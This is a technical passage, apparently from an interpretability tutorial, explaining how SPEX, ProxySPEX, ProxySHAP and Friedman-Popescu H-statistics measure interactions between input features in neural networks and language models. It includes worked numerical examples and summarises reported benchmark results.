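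A weighted sum cannot represent interactions. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with "Her acting never fails to impress". Both "never" and "fails" sound negative, but together they are praise. Suppose a network's sentiment score is 4 with both words, −2 with only "never", −4 with only "fails" and 2 with neither. On average, keeping "never" raises the score by 2 and keeping "fails" doesn't change it. The best weighted sum therefore predicts 1 when "never" is present and −1 when it is absent. It is off by 3 in all four cases, and its fidelity is only 0.1.

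### Fourier coefficients

To include the interaction, ProxySPEX writes the output as a sum of Fourier coefficients, one for every set of words. If $f(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are present, the coefficient for a set $T$ is

$$F(T)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}f(S),$$

where $n$ is the number of words and the sum covers all $2^n$ maskings. Each output counts with a plus sign if an even number of the words in $T$ are present, and with a minus sign if the number is odd. The table gives the signs for the two-word example.

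| Words present | Score | Sign for "never" | Sign for "fails" | Sign for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 4 | − | − | + |
| only "never" | −2 | − | + | − |
| only "fails" | −4 | + | − | − |
| neither | 2 | + | + | + |

The coefficient for "never" is (−4 + 2 − 4 + 2)/4 = −1. The formula subtracts the outputs with the word present, so a word that raises the score has a negative coefficient. The coefficient for "fails" is (−4 − 2 + 4 + 2)/4 = 0, and the coefficient for the pair is (4 + 2 + 4 + 2)/4 = 3. The coefficient for the empty set is the average score, which is 0 here.

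Adding the coefficients with the same signs gives back each score. With both words present, for example, the sum is 0 + 1 − 0 + 3 = 4. The squared coefficients, excluding the empty set's, add up to the variance of the scores, 1 + 0 + 9 = 10. The interaction therefore accounts for 90% of the variance, which is the share the weighted sum left unexplained. If we treat presence and absence as the two values of each feature, the pair's H² is also 0.9.

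The difference of differences is 12, which is four times the pair's coefficient. With more words, four times the coefficient is the average difference of differences over all maskings of the other words, known as the Banzhaf interaction index. The Shapley interaction index averages the same quantities but gives equal total weight to each possible number of other words present.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) instead writes the output as a sum of AND interactions, each of which counts only when all its words are present. In the example, the sum starts at 2, "never" adds −4, "fails" adds −6 and the pair adds 12, for a total of 4. With all $2^n$ terms, either kind of sum matches any network exactly on every masking, but a useful surrogate has to come close with few terms. Kang and colleagues prefer Fourier coefficients because small errors in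 the outputs remain small in the coefficients. The pair's Fourier coefficient averages four outputs and their errors, whereas its AND term adds them up.

### SPEX and its designed queries

A text of 256 words has $2^{256}$ maskings, so nobody can compute its coefficients from the definition. Kang and colleagues report that, for language models, nearly all the coefficients are close to zero and the large ones belong to small sets of words. SPEX, the forerunner of ProxySPEX, relies on both of these regularities.

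The method chooses its maskings so that each calculation adds several coefficients together. Suppose we query only inputs in which "never" and "fails" are both present or both absent. The scores are 4 and 2. Half their sum is 3, which equals the pair's coefficient plus the empty set's, but we can't yet tell which of them is large. We then reverse whether "never" is present in each query, so that exactly one of the two words is present. The scores are −2 and −4, and half their sum is −3. The sign has changed, so the large coefficient must involve "never". Reversing "fails" instead also changes the sign, so the large coefficient is the pair's.

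This saves nothing with two words, because it uses all four maskings. With hundreds of words, each calculation sums a huge number of coefficients, but often only one is large, and the pattern of sign changes identifies its words. SPEX chooses the reversals with an error-correcting code, like those that protect messages on a noisy line, so it can still identify the words when the smaller coefficients make the signs less clear.

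Earlier interaction methods could handle only about 20 parts of an input, because they listed every possible interaction up to a given order, while SPEX can handle about 1,000. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 10,000 fresh maskings of each input. On long inputs, its fidelity was up to 20% better than that of methods that score parts one at a time. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about several Wikipedia articles, SPEX also outperformed other interaction methods at recovering the sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

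The drawback is the number of queries, which Butler and colleagues put at about 20,000 for an input with 100 parts. SPEX can also fail if a network has many coefficients of similar size, because the sums then mix several large ones.

### ProxySPEX step by step

ProxySPEX replaces the designed queries with random ones and leaves the search for interactions to boosted trees:

1. Draw random maskings of the input, giving each part an equal chance of being present or absent, and record the network's output for each masking.
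2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to these outputs, with the presence of each part as a feature. Cross-validation chooses the depth, the number of trees (from 500 to 5,000) and the learning rate.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees, which takes no further queries.
4. Keep only the largest coefficients. On movie reviews and captioned images, about 200 gave the same fidelity as the full set.
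5. Optionally, re-estimate the remaining coefficients by regression on the network's recorded outputs, and use the new values if they reduce the cross-validation error.

Step 3 works upwards from the leaves of each tree. For example, a tree might split on "never" and then, in both branches, on "fails", giving four leaves, each with a score. In the branch without "never", the scores are 2 without "fails" and −4 with it. The branch's average is half their sum, −1, and its coefficient for "fails" is half their difference, 3. In the branch with "never", the scores are −2 without "fails" and 4 with it, so the average is 1 and the coefficient for "fails" is −3.

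The same rule then combines the two branches. Half the sum of their coefficients for "fails" is 0, which is the whole tree's coefficient for "fails". Half the difference of those coefficients is (3 + 3)/2 = 3, which is the tree's coefficient for the pair. Applying the rule to the branches' averages gives 0 for the empty set and −1 for "never". All four values match those from the definition. For an ensemble, the auditor adds up the coefficients of all the trees.

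A tree of depth 5 can have up to $4^5$ = 1,024 nonzero coefficients, and an ensemble has many trees. Step 4 keeps about 200 coefficients so that the result is short enough to read. Butler and colleagues chose boosted trees because they predicted masked outputs better than random forests, small neural networks or a weighted sum did. Boosted trees apparently did better because large interactions in these networks tend to contain smaller ones.

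### The query budget

Butler and colleagues set the number of queries at $\alpha\, n \log_2 n$, with $\alpha$ equal to 2, 4, 6 or 8. They based the formula on the theory of sparse signal recovery, where the required number of measurements grows with the number of nonzero terms and the logarithm of the number of candidate terms. They assume that the number of nonzero terms grows in proportion to $n$. There are about $n^d$ candidate terms of order $d$, and the logarithm of $n^d$ is $d \log n$. The theory does not apply exactly, so the formula is only a rule of thumb.

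For a review of 256 words at the largest setting, the budget is

$$8 \times 256 \times \log_2 256 = 8\times 256\times 8 = 16{,}384$$

calls. The review has 32,640 pairs of words, so this is only about one call for every two pairs. The method can succeed with so few because every masking tests thousands of pairs at once. An interface that answers 100 queries per second would take less than three minutes. A review of 512 words needs 36,864 calls at the same setting.

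### Fidelity and savings

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with a weighted sum fitted by lasso. They calculated fidelity on 1,000 fresh maskings of each input. The last column shows ProxySPEX's gain in fidelity over the weighted sum, from the smallest budget to the largest.

| Task | Network | Inputs tested | Parts per input | Gain in fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of movie reviews | DistilBERT | 20 | 256–512 words | 28% to 31% |
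| DROP, questions about a paragraph | Llama | 50 | 256–512 words | 14% to 19% |
| HotpotQA, questions about several articles | Llama | 50 | 64–128 sentences | 11% to 26% |
| MS-COCO, matching images and captions | CLIP | 50 | 60–85 image patches and words | 4% to 20% |

For the two question-answering tasks, the paper's main text names Llama models with 8 billion parameters, while its appendix names one with 3 billion.

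The lasso is a stronger baseline than Shapley values for single parts. When those values were used as the weights in a sum, their fidelity in the SPEX experiments was below zero, meaning they predicted masked outputs worse than the average output would. The lasso's fidelity stopped improving as the budget grew, because a weighted sum can't represent interactions however much data it has, while ProxySPEX continued to improve.

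Butler and colleagues report that SPEX needed 8.6 to 12.8 times as many calls to the network as ProxySPEX to reach the same fidelity on the reviews, and 6.7 to 9.0 times as many on the captioned images. With ProxySPEX, total time fell less than the number of calls did, to about a third on the reviews and a fifth on the images, because fitting the trees also takes time. The reduction in time is larger when each call is slow.

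A second experiment tested the surrogates on the network itself. Each surrogate chose three to seven parts whose removal should change the output most, and Butler and colleagues then queried the network without them. Removing the parts ProxySPEX chose changed the output over 20% more than removing those the lasso chose.

### Attention heads as features

The auditor can also mask parts of the network instead of parts of its input. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each of the 32 layers has 32 attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another. Butler and colleagues took three layers at a time and treated each of the 96 heads as a feature. They masked a head by setting its output to zero and scaled up the remaining heads in the layer to compensate.

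The surrogate was fitted to predict the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. For each group of layers, accuracy was measured for 5,000 random selections of heads, which took about 1.7 seconds each, or nearly two and a half hours in total. The table shows how much of the variation in the fitted surrogate comes from single heads and how much from interactions.

| Layers | Single heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers |
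|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

Interactions account for a fifth of the variation in the first three layers and about half in the last three. The whole increase comes from interactions between heads in the same layer. These are shares of the surrogate's variation, not the model's.

Butler and colleagues then used the surrogate to choose which heads to remove. They kept 50%, 66% or 83% of the heads and measured accuracy on the 111 questions they had set aside. ProxySPEX's selections did better than both the lasso's and the best of 5,000 random selections, with gains of 1% to 11%. A gain of 1% on 111 questions is about one more correct answer, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

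The features can also be training examples. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to an image classifier's 50,000 training images, using existing results from 300,000 models, each trained on a random half of the images. ProxySPEX found pairs of near-duplicate images whose joint effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that the code for SPEX and ProxySPEX is now part of the SHAP-IQ software package.

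### ProxySHAP

ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues introduced in May 2026, also masks one input at random and fits boosted trees to the network's outputs. It then uses the leaf-by-leaf formula described earlier to compute each Shapley or Banzhaf interaction directly from the trees, without Fourier coefficients or truncation. On nine datasets, this was usually between two and more than 10,000 times as fast as going through Fourier coefficients, with the largest speedups for deep trees.

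The trees may still have missed some of the network's behaviour, so ProxySHAP can add a correction. It rests on the fact that interactions add up:

$$\text{interaction in the network} = \text{interaction in the trees} + \text{interaction in the residuals}.$$

The residuals are the network's outputs minus the trees' predictions. Suppose the trees predict 3 with both words, −2 with only "never", −3 with only "fails" and 2 with neither. The interaction in the trees is the difference of differences, 3 − (−2) − (−3) + 2 = 10. The residuals, in the same order, are 1, 0, −1 and 0, so their interaction is 1 − 0 − (−1) + 0 = 2. The two interactions add up to 12, the network's true interaction.

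When there are many words, the auditor has residuals for only a small sample of the maskings and has to estimate this second term from them. Suppose we draw one of the four maskings at random, give its residual the sign it has in the difference of differences, and multiply by four because we sampled one masking in four. The estimate is 4 for two of the maskings and 0 for the other two, so it averages the correct value, 2, but is always off by 2. If we skipped the trees and applied the same method to the network's outputs, the estimates would be 16, 8, 16 and 8, which average 12 but vary twice as much. Fitting the trees first leaves less to estimate and so reduces the random error.

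The correction can also do harm, because its random error grows with the number of parts and with the order of the interaction. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts. For pairs in larger inputs, the queries should far outnumber the parts, which in their experiments meant more than 10,000 queries. They use the same queries to fit the trees and to estimate the correction, because splitting them between the two tasks gave worse results.

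### The comparison on 54 datasets

Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with ProxySPEX and several older methods on 54 datasets, usually explaining 30 inputs from each. For models with up to 25 features, they calculated the true interactions by querying every masking (over 33 million for 25 features). For larger tabular datasets, they explained tree ensembles, because the leaf formula gives their interactions exactly.

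ProxySHAP generally had the smallest error, often by a factor of ten or much more. Among the other methods, ProxySPEX was best with few queries and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, was best with many. KernelSHAP-IQ was more accurate than ProxySHAP on some datasets with about 30 features when given many queries, but the computation it needs grows so fast that it is impractical for many features. In these tests, ProxySPEX used the same default trees as ProxySHAP instead of tuning its own. This makes it easier to compare what the two methods do with the trees, but ProxySPEX might do better with its usual tuning.

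The tree settings also mattered. Thies and colleagues used 100 trees with a depth of up to 6 by default, but for inputs with more than 1,000 features, 2,000 trees with a depth of up to 3 gave much smaller errors.

Thies and colleagues caution that a tree surrogate may have an advantage when the model it imitates is also a tree ensemble. The imitated model was a tree ensemble for 24 of the 54 datasets, including every one with more than 35 features. They point out that ProxySHAP also did best on other kinds of models, including image and language networks, networks for molecules, and TabPFN, a neural network for tables. This answers the concern for small inputs, but for larger inputs to a neural network, the evidence comes from CLIP, where the true interactions are unknown.

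CLIP measures how well an image matches a text. Thies and colleagues explained the scores that two versions of CLIP gave to 200 pairs of images and captions, using between 1,000 and 100,000 model calls. Each pair had about 60 to 72 image patches and pieces of text. Since they had no true values for comparison, they added and deleted these parts in order of estimated importance and measured how quickly the score rose or fell. ProxySHAP did better than both ProxySPEX and the regression method designed for this task. The correction did not improve the result and made the calculation take about ten times as long, which is consistent with the advice to omit it for inputs of this size.

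### How these scores differ from H

ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP scores are local, meaning they describe one input, while H is global. For tabular data, Thies and colleagues mask a feature by replacing its value with values from 50 reference rows and averaging the outputs. The resulting scores can be positive or negative, whereas H is never negative.

An auditor can turn local scores into a global one by repeating the procedure for many inputs and averaging the absolute scores, but the model calls add up. For 100 reviews of 256 words at the largest setting, ProxySPEX would take 1.6 million calls. Averaging also makes sense only if each feature means the same thing in every input, as a column in a table does and the seventh word of a review does not.

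The scores also measure the effect of a feature's presence rather than of changes in its value. For an applicant with an income of 30,000 and debts of 10,000, ProxySHAP can show how much the two together change the predicted risk, compared with hiding one or both, but not what would happen at an income of 60,000. Partial dependence covers the whole range of values, so H can detect an interaction that appears only at values this applicant doesn't have. For text, presence is the natural thing to measure, because a word has no range of values.

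### What a fidelity of 0.8 leaves unexplained

All these scores come from the surrogate, so they are evidence about the network only if the surrogate's fidelity is high. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions from poorly fitting trees may not represent the network's reasoning. On HotpotQA, even the best average fidelity was below 0.4. The surrogate therefore failed to capture more than 60% of the variation in the Llama model's outputs, although it was up to 26% better than a weighted sum.

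A fidelity of 0.8 leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, so the surrogate's root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45 standard deviations of the network's output. With ProxySPEX's random maskings, the squared errors of all the Fourier coefficients add up to the surrogate's mean squared error, so no single coefficient can be wrong by more than 0.45 standard deviations. If the surrogate has a coefficient of 0.6 for a pair, the network's own coefficient must be at least 0.15, and the network does have that interaction. It may have no interaction for a pair whose surrogate coefficient is only 0.1. The surrogate could also miss a pair whose coefficient in the network is 0.45, which is an average difference of differences of 1.8 standard deviations.

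These are worst cases, and the error usually spreads over many coefficients, but only higher fidelity tightens the guarantee. At a fidelity of 0.98, no coefficient can be wrong by more than 0.14 standard deviations.

An auditor should report the fidelity of both the trees and a weighted sum, because high fidelity from the trees alone doesn't show that interactions matter. If a weighted sum reaches 0.78 and the trees reach 0.80, nearly everything the trees explain comes from the features' separate effects. In the "never fails" example, the weighted sum reaches 0.1 and trees can reach 1, so the interaction is essential.

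Fidelity also depends on which maskings the auditor tests. When each of 256 words is equally likely to be kept or removed, almost every masking keeps between 104 and 152 of them, so the test includes hardly any texts close to the original. Suppose a network's score is 1 when a particular word is present and −1 when it is absent, and the network adds 2 when ten other words are all present. Only one random masking in 1,024 keeps all ten, so a surrogate that omits their effect still has a fidelity of 0.996. For the full text, however, it predicts about 1 when the network's score is 3.

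ProxySHAP reduces this problem by choosing each possible number of present parts with equal probability, so nearly complete texts come up more often. With either method, the auditor should also compare the surrogate with the network on the full input and on versions with only a few parts masked, because the full input is the one the audit has to explain.

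## Interactions among three or more of many inputs

When a feature's one-against-all H is high but none of its pairwise H values are, the auditor needs a statistic for larger groups to find out which features interact. The auditor also needs a way to choose the groups, because a network with many inputs has too many groups to test them all.

### The three-way H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu extend H to three features $x_j$, $x_k$ and $x_l$:

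$$H_{jkl}^2=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat F_{jkl}^{(i)}-\hat F_{jk}^{(i)}-\hat F_{jl}^{(i)}-\hat F_{kl}^{(i)}+\hat F_j^{(i)}+\hat F_k^{(i)}+\hat F_l^{(i)}\right]^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat F_{jkl}^{(i)}\right]^2}$$

Each term is a centred partial dependence at row $i$'s values. For independent inputs, the joint partial dependence of three features contains their main effects, pairwise interactions and three-way interaction. Subtracting the three pairwise partial dependences removes each pairwise interaction once, but it removes each main effect twice because every feature belongs to two pairs. Adding the three single-feature partial dependences cancels the extra subtraction, so only the three-way interaction remains.

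For example, let $f = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, where each input is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. The table shows how to compute the numerator when all three inputs are 1.

| Features | Partial dependence | Value at (1, 1, 1) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | +3 |
| 1 and 2 | $x_1+x_1x_2$ | 2 | −2 |
| 1 and 3 | $x_1$ | 1 | −1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
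| 1 | $x_1$ | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1, which is the value of $x_1x_2x_3$ at this point. They also add up to $x_1x_2x_3$ at the other seven points. The square of $x_1x_2x_3$ is always 1 and the joint partial dependence has a variance of 3, so the three-way H² is 1/3.

The signs keep alternating for larger groups. With four features, the auditor starts with the partial dependence on all four, subtracts the four for triples, adds the six for pairs and subtracts the four for single features. A group of $k$ features needs $2^k-1$ partial dependences in all.

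Like pairwise H², three-way H² can be high for a group with a negligible joint effect. To rank groups, the auditor should therefore again use the unscaled form, which *hstats* offers for triples as well as pairs.

### The number of groups

A network with 1,000 inputs has 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. The table shows the computation needed to find the partial dependence of every group, using 500 rows of data and a network that processes a million rows per second.

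| Features per group | Groups | Network calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 250 million | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 499,500 | 125 billion | 35 hours |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 42 trillion | 1.3 years |
| 4 | 41,417,124,750 | 10 quadrillion | 328 years |

A faster computer would make it feasible to test triples, but each feature added to a group multiplies the work by a factor in the hundreds. The auditor therefore has to leave most groups untested.

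### Searching step by step

Friedman and Popescu work upwards from single features:

1. Compute the one-against-all statistic for every feature, and keep the features that interact with something.
2. Compute pairwise H between each of these features and the others.
3. If a feature interacts with two or more others, compute three-way H to find out whether it interacts with each of them separately or with both jointly.

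In their artificial data with 100 features, this search found the three-way interaction in the term $9\prod_{j=1}^{3}e^{-3(1-x_j)^2}$. The term suits the method because its pairwise interactions are strong enough for the second step to find easily, with H² of about 0.20 for each of the three pairs. Over the ten values that each feature can take, main effects account for 63% of the term's variance, pairwise interactions for 31% and the three-way interaction for only 5%.

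The search fails on $f = x_1x_2x_3$ with independent inputs of ±1. Each feature passes the first step with a one-against-all H of 1, but every pairwise H is 0/0, so the search stops at the second step. The three-way H is 1, because the joint partial dependence of all three features is the function itself and the six lower-order partial dependences are zero.

With a finite sample of rows, the pairwise partial dependences are close to zero but not exactly zero. For 500 rows, the unscaled pairwise H is typically about 0.08, compared with 1 for the triple. An auditor who sees these values should suspect a larger group.

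The remedy is to go straight from the first step to the triples, as *hstats* does. It computes three-way H for every triple among the features with the highest one-against-all values, whatever their pairwise values. Its documentation suggests keeping roughly the cube root of the number of features. For 1,000 inputs that means 10 features, which form 120 triples and need 30 million calls. This works as long as all three features in the interaction rank among the top 10, so a network with many separate interactions may need a longer list.

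### Greedy trees miss pure products

A tree surrogate doesn't necessarily avoid this problem, even though a path in a tree can contain many features. Tree algorithms are greedy, meaning they choose one split at a time, always the one that reduces the squared error most. Suppose a fraud network flags a payment when exactly one of the card and the shop is foreign, and half of the cards and half of the shops are foreign, independently of each other. The network then flags 50% of payments with foreign cards and 50% of payments with domestic ones, so splitting on the card doesn't reduce the error, and neither does splitting on the shop. Splitting on one and then the other would predict every flag, but a greedy algorithm evaluates each split on its own.

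If we code domestic as 1 and foreign as −1, this rule is the product $x_1x_2$. Pairwise H detects it, since H² is 1. A tree finds it only after splitting on one of the two features by chance, which becomes less likely as the number of irrelevant features grows. With $x_1x_2x_3$, the tree has to split on two of the features by chance before splitting on the third helps.

Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, proved how serious this is. For a product of two among $d$ features, the probability that a given input's path through a greedy tree contains either relevant feature is at most

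$$\frac{2(\log_2 n+2)}{d-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of training rows. The proof assumes that every feature takes each of two values with equal probability. Tan and colleagues concede that this is unlikely to describe any real dataset, but it exactly describes the random maskings in ProxySPEX. For a review of 256 words, the largest ProxySPEX budget was 16,384 maskings. The formula then gives 2 × 16/255, or about 13%. If the network's output were a product of this kind, a single greedy tree would on average leave at least 87% of the variance unexplained. To learn such a product reliably, greedy trees need a number of rows that grows exponentially with the number of features.

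The proof also covers random forests. It does not cover boosting, where each new tree is another chance to split on the right feature by accident, although boosted trees normally choose their splits in the same greedy way.

The problem appears even with few features. Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*, simulated 500 rows with six independent features between 0 and 1. The outcome was ten times the product of $x_1-0.5$ and $x_2-0.5$, plus the sum of the other four features and some noise. Always predicting the average gave a mean squared error of 1.03, and a tuned random forest gave 0.51. Two modified forests did better. Interaction Forests, which can split on two features at once, had an error of 0.15, and Random Split Random Forests, which make a random split before choosing the best next one, had an error of 0.19. Even with a million rows, the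 ordinary forest's error was larger than the modified forests' errors with 5,000. When the interacting features also had main effects, the ordinary forest was about as accurate as the modified ones.

An auditor could fit either modified forest to a network's outputs, but both look only two features ahead. Blum and colleagues note that handling larger groups of features would require more random splits before each choice.

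Tan and colleagues cite proofs that a two-layer network can learn a product of two features from a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$, and a product of $k$ features from roughly $d^{k-1}$ examples. A network may therefore rely on an interaction that a tree surrogate trained on the same amount of data would miss.

### What makes a large interaction easy to find

Trees can learn an interaction among several features if effects involving fewer features guide the earlier splits. Tan and colleagues show that the decisive condition is the merged staircase property, which holds when the function's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new feature. The function $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ has this property. Its main effects lead a tree to split on $x_1$ and $x_2$, after which a split on $x_3$ reduces the error. For functions with this property, except in special cases where effects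 cancel, the number of rows needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

The stepwise search needs a different condition, as the table shows. The last column assumes many irrelevant features.

| Function | Pairwise H² | Three-way H² | Does the stepwise search reach the triple? | Do greedy trees learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 0/0 for every pair | 1 | no | no |
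| $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | 0 for every pair | 1/3 | no | yes |
| $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ | 1/2 for (1, 2), none for the others | 1/3 | no, because only one pair interacts | yes |
| $9\prod e^{-3(1-x_j)^2}$ | 0.20 for every pair | 0.05 | yes | yes |

The search can work for the third function if the auditor relaxes the last step by testing each interacting pair with every other feature that passed the first step. For the second function, the auditor has to skip testing pairs. An audit that uses both H and a tree surrogate will therefore find some triples that either method alone would miss, but only one-against-all and three-way H detect the pure product in the first row.

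### Evidence for hierarchy in language models

In practice, searches rely on the assumption that strong high-order interactions come with strong lower-order ones. Butler and colleagues call such interactions hierarchical and built ProxySPEX around them. They measure hierarchy with the direct subset rate. Let $\mathcal F_k$ be the groups of features with the $k$ largest Fourier coefficients. Then

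$$\text{DSR}(f,k)=\frac1k\sum_{S\in\mathcal F_k}\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf 1\{S\setminus\{i\}\in\mathcal F_k\}.$$

For each group $S$ in the list, the auditor removes each feature separately and computes the share of the resulting smaller groups that are also in the list. The rate is the average of these shares over all $k$ groups, with the empty set scoring 1 by convention. Suppose the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The first three groups each score 1, and {1, 3} scores 1/2 because {1} is in the list but {3} is not. The rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 7/8.

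Butler and colleagues took 20 samples from two tasks, judging movie reviews and matching images with captions. The direct subset rate was above 80% for every list length they tried.

That figure alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because single features score 1 whenever the empty set is in the list. Suppose a list of 100 groups contains the empty set, 80 single features and 19 pairs, and none of the features in the pairs is also listed on its own. The rate is 81% even though none of the interactions is hierarchical.

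The staircase rate, another of their measures, rules out this explanation. It is the share of listed groups that one can build by adding one feature at a time, with every intermediate group also in the list. The rate would be only 81% in the example, but Butler and colleagues found rates of nearly 100%. Their strictest measure, which requires every subset of a group to be in the list, fell somewhat for longer lists but stayed high. Large interactions in these samples therefore nearly always had smaller ones leading up to them, though some of their subsets were missing from the lists.

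Hierarchy should be common in masked text because a rule that requires several words together automatically creates lower-order effects: removing any one of the words lowers the average score. Suppose a network adds 8 to its score when three particular words are all present and adds nothing otherwise. The empty set, the three single words, the three pairs and the triple then all have Fourier coefficients of 1 or −1. Rules in which one word reverses another's effect do not guarantee these lower-order effects. In the "never fails" example, the pair had a coefficient of 3, while the single words had −1 and 0.

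Butler and colleagues also simulated a function without any hierarchy. They drew ten random groups of five features, gave each group a random coefficient and left out the effects of smaller groups. Boosted trees predicted this function poorly. When the simulation included every subset of each group, boosted trees did far better than random forests, small neural networks and weighted sums.

An auditor can notice such a failure because a missing interaction lowers the surrogate's fidelity on fresh maskings. Low fidelity doesn't identify the interacting features, but changing the maskings may help. If each word stays with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5, its two values are no longer equally likely, and a pure product acquires main effects. For a product of two words, each main effect accounts for 20% of the variance, which is enough to guide a tree's first split. For a product of three, each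 accounts for about 5%.

### Is the evidence circular?

Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on each sample until its fidelity exceeded 0.9, then measured hierarchy among only the Fourier coefficients it had recovered. SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that these belong to small groups of features. Kang and colleagues set its error-correcting code to handle groups of up to about five features, because larger ones were rare in their experiments. These coefficients therefore can't show that networks lack interactions among, say, eight words.

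The evidence for hierarchy is less circular because SPEX identifies each group from its own pattern of sign changes, whether or not the smaller groups inside it have large coefficients. SPEX could therefore have found pure products of three or four words if these networks had relied on them. The high fidelity also limits what SPEX missed, because at 0.9 all the missing coefficients together account for at most 10% of the variance over random maskings. That 10% could still easily include the effect of a large group of words that matters mostly when the text is nearly complete.

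The choice of tasks is a bigger concern, because the hierarchy results come from movie reviews and captioned images, where a few hundred coefficients reproduce the output well. On HotpotQA, where ProxySPEX's average fidelity stayed below 0.4, the unexplained part could consist of many small interactions, large groups or pure products. The trees' poor fit might even mean that hierarchy does not hold there. SPEX does not depend on hierarchy, so running it with a larger query budget on the questions where the trees fit worst would be a useful test.

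### Which orders networks learn

Recent results are mixed, partly because studies use the word "order" in different ways and partly because some assume what an auditor would want to find out. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* compared language models' outputs with the sum of only the strongest interactions, for every way of masking an input. The top 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to match the outputs closely. This shows that few interactions matter, but it doesn't show that each of them involves only a few inputs.

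Two papers explain the sparsity with a theorem whose first condition is that the network has no extremely high-order interactions. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) defends this condition by arguing that such interactions usually represent overfitted patterns, which a well-trained network is unlikely to learn. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) uses a similar condition. Both papers then check that most measured interactions are weak, which supports the conclusion that interactions are sparse but does not test whether extremely high-order ones are absent.

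*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) gives a reason to expect networks to learn low-order interactions. Training adjusts a network's weights using a gradient, which averages each weight's effect on the error over many examples. A high-order interaction may matter a lot in individual examples but add little to this average, unless it correlates with the labels after training has accounted for simpler effects. The number of possible interactions of order $k$ also grows roughly as the $k$-th power of the number of features, so any one is hard to pick out. The argument relies on an assumption about how quickly these correlations shrink, and it concerns what networks learn easily rather than what a particular network has learned.

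Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, measured interactions between pairs of inputs in networks for images, text, three-dimensional shapes and other data. They use "order" to mean the number $m$ of other inputs present, and for each $m$ they average the pair's joint effect over contexts of that size. The averages were large when few or nearly all of the other inputs were present and small in between. They attribute the dip to training, where the gradient is least consistent for middle values of $m$ because those have the most possible contexts.

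Networks can still have interactions among a moderate number of features despite this result. If a network had only pairwise interactions, a pair's joint effect would be the same in every context and the curve would be flat. The dip therefore shows that larger interactions exist, but a single three-way interaction is enough to produce it. In $x_1x_2x_3$, with 1 for present and −1 for masked, the joint effect of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is −4 when $x_3$ is masked and 4 when it is present. If these are three of many inputs, the average joint effect is close to −4 in small contexts and close to 4 in nearly complete ones, and the two values cancel when half of the inputs are present.

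Deng and colleagues also changed the training objective to favour different context sizes. Networks trained to favour small contexts generalised better and were more robust, whereas those trained to favour large ones fitted complex structure better. The interactions in a network therefore depend on its training, so an auditor can't assume that results for one network apply to another.

*Do ResNets Route?* (2026) appears to contradict the evidence that low-order interactions dominate. It examined two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which have 8 and 16 branches that a researcher can switch off. It tried every combination of branches and calculated the AND interactions among them. The sum of squared interactions was largest at order 5 for ResNet-18 and order 10 for ResNet-34, above the midpoints of 4 and 8.

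These interactions are among parts of the network rather than inputs, and their peaks should be compared with those expected from pure noise, not with the midpoint. An AND interaction of order $k$ adds and subtracts $2^k$ outputs, so random variation makes its average square grow as $2^k$. If the outputs were pure noise, the expected sum of squares would be largest at orders 5 and 6 for 8 branches, and at order 11 for 16 branches. The measured peaks are almost the same, so they are weak evidence that the networks depend on large groups of branches. A spectrum of Fourier coefficients would be more informative, since their expected size under pure noise is the same at every order.

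### Random error grows with the order

Even if the auditor knows which groups to examine, larger groups are harder to measure. ProxySHAP can correct its tree surrogate by estimating the interactions in the residuals from random maskings. Thies and colleagues proved that, for Shapley interactions of order $k\ge 2$, the variance of this kind of estimate is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\lVert \nu\rVert_\infty^2\; n^{k-1}}{Q},$$

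where $n$ is the number of parts in the input, $Q$ is the number of network calls and $\lVert \nu\rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of the function being measured, here the residuals. Doubling the number of calls halves this bound. Raising the order by one multiplies it by $n$. A surrogate that fits well has small residuals, which lowers the bound.

The growth comes from a few rare maskings that have large weights. The Shapley index gives equal total weight to each possible number of other parts present, including none. Calculating a triple's interaction with no other parts present requires, among other outputs, the output for the masking that keeps exactly those three parts. With 1,000 parts, 166,167,000 maskings keep exactly three. A random sample will almost certainly omit the right one, and if the sample does include it, the estimate multiplies that residual by about 167 million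 before averaging over all the calls.

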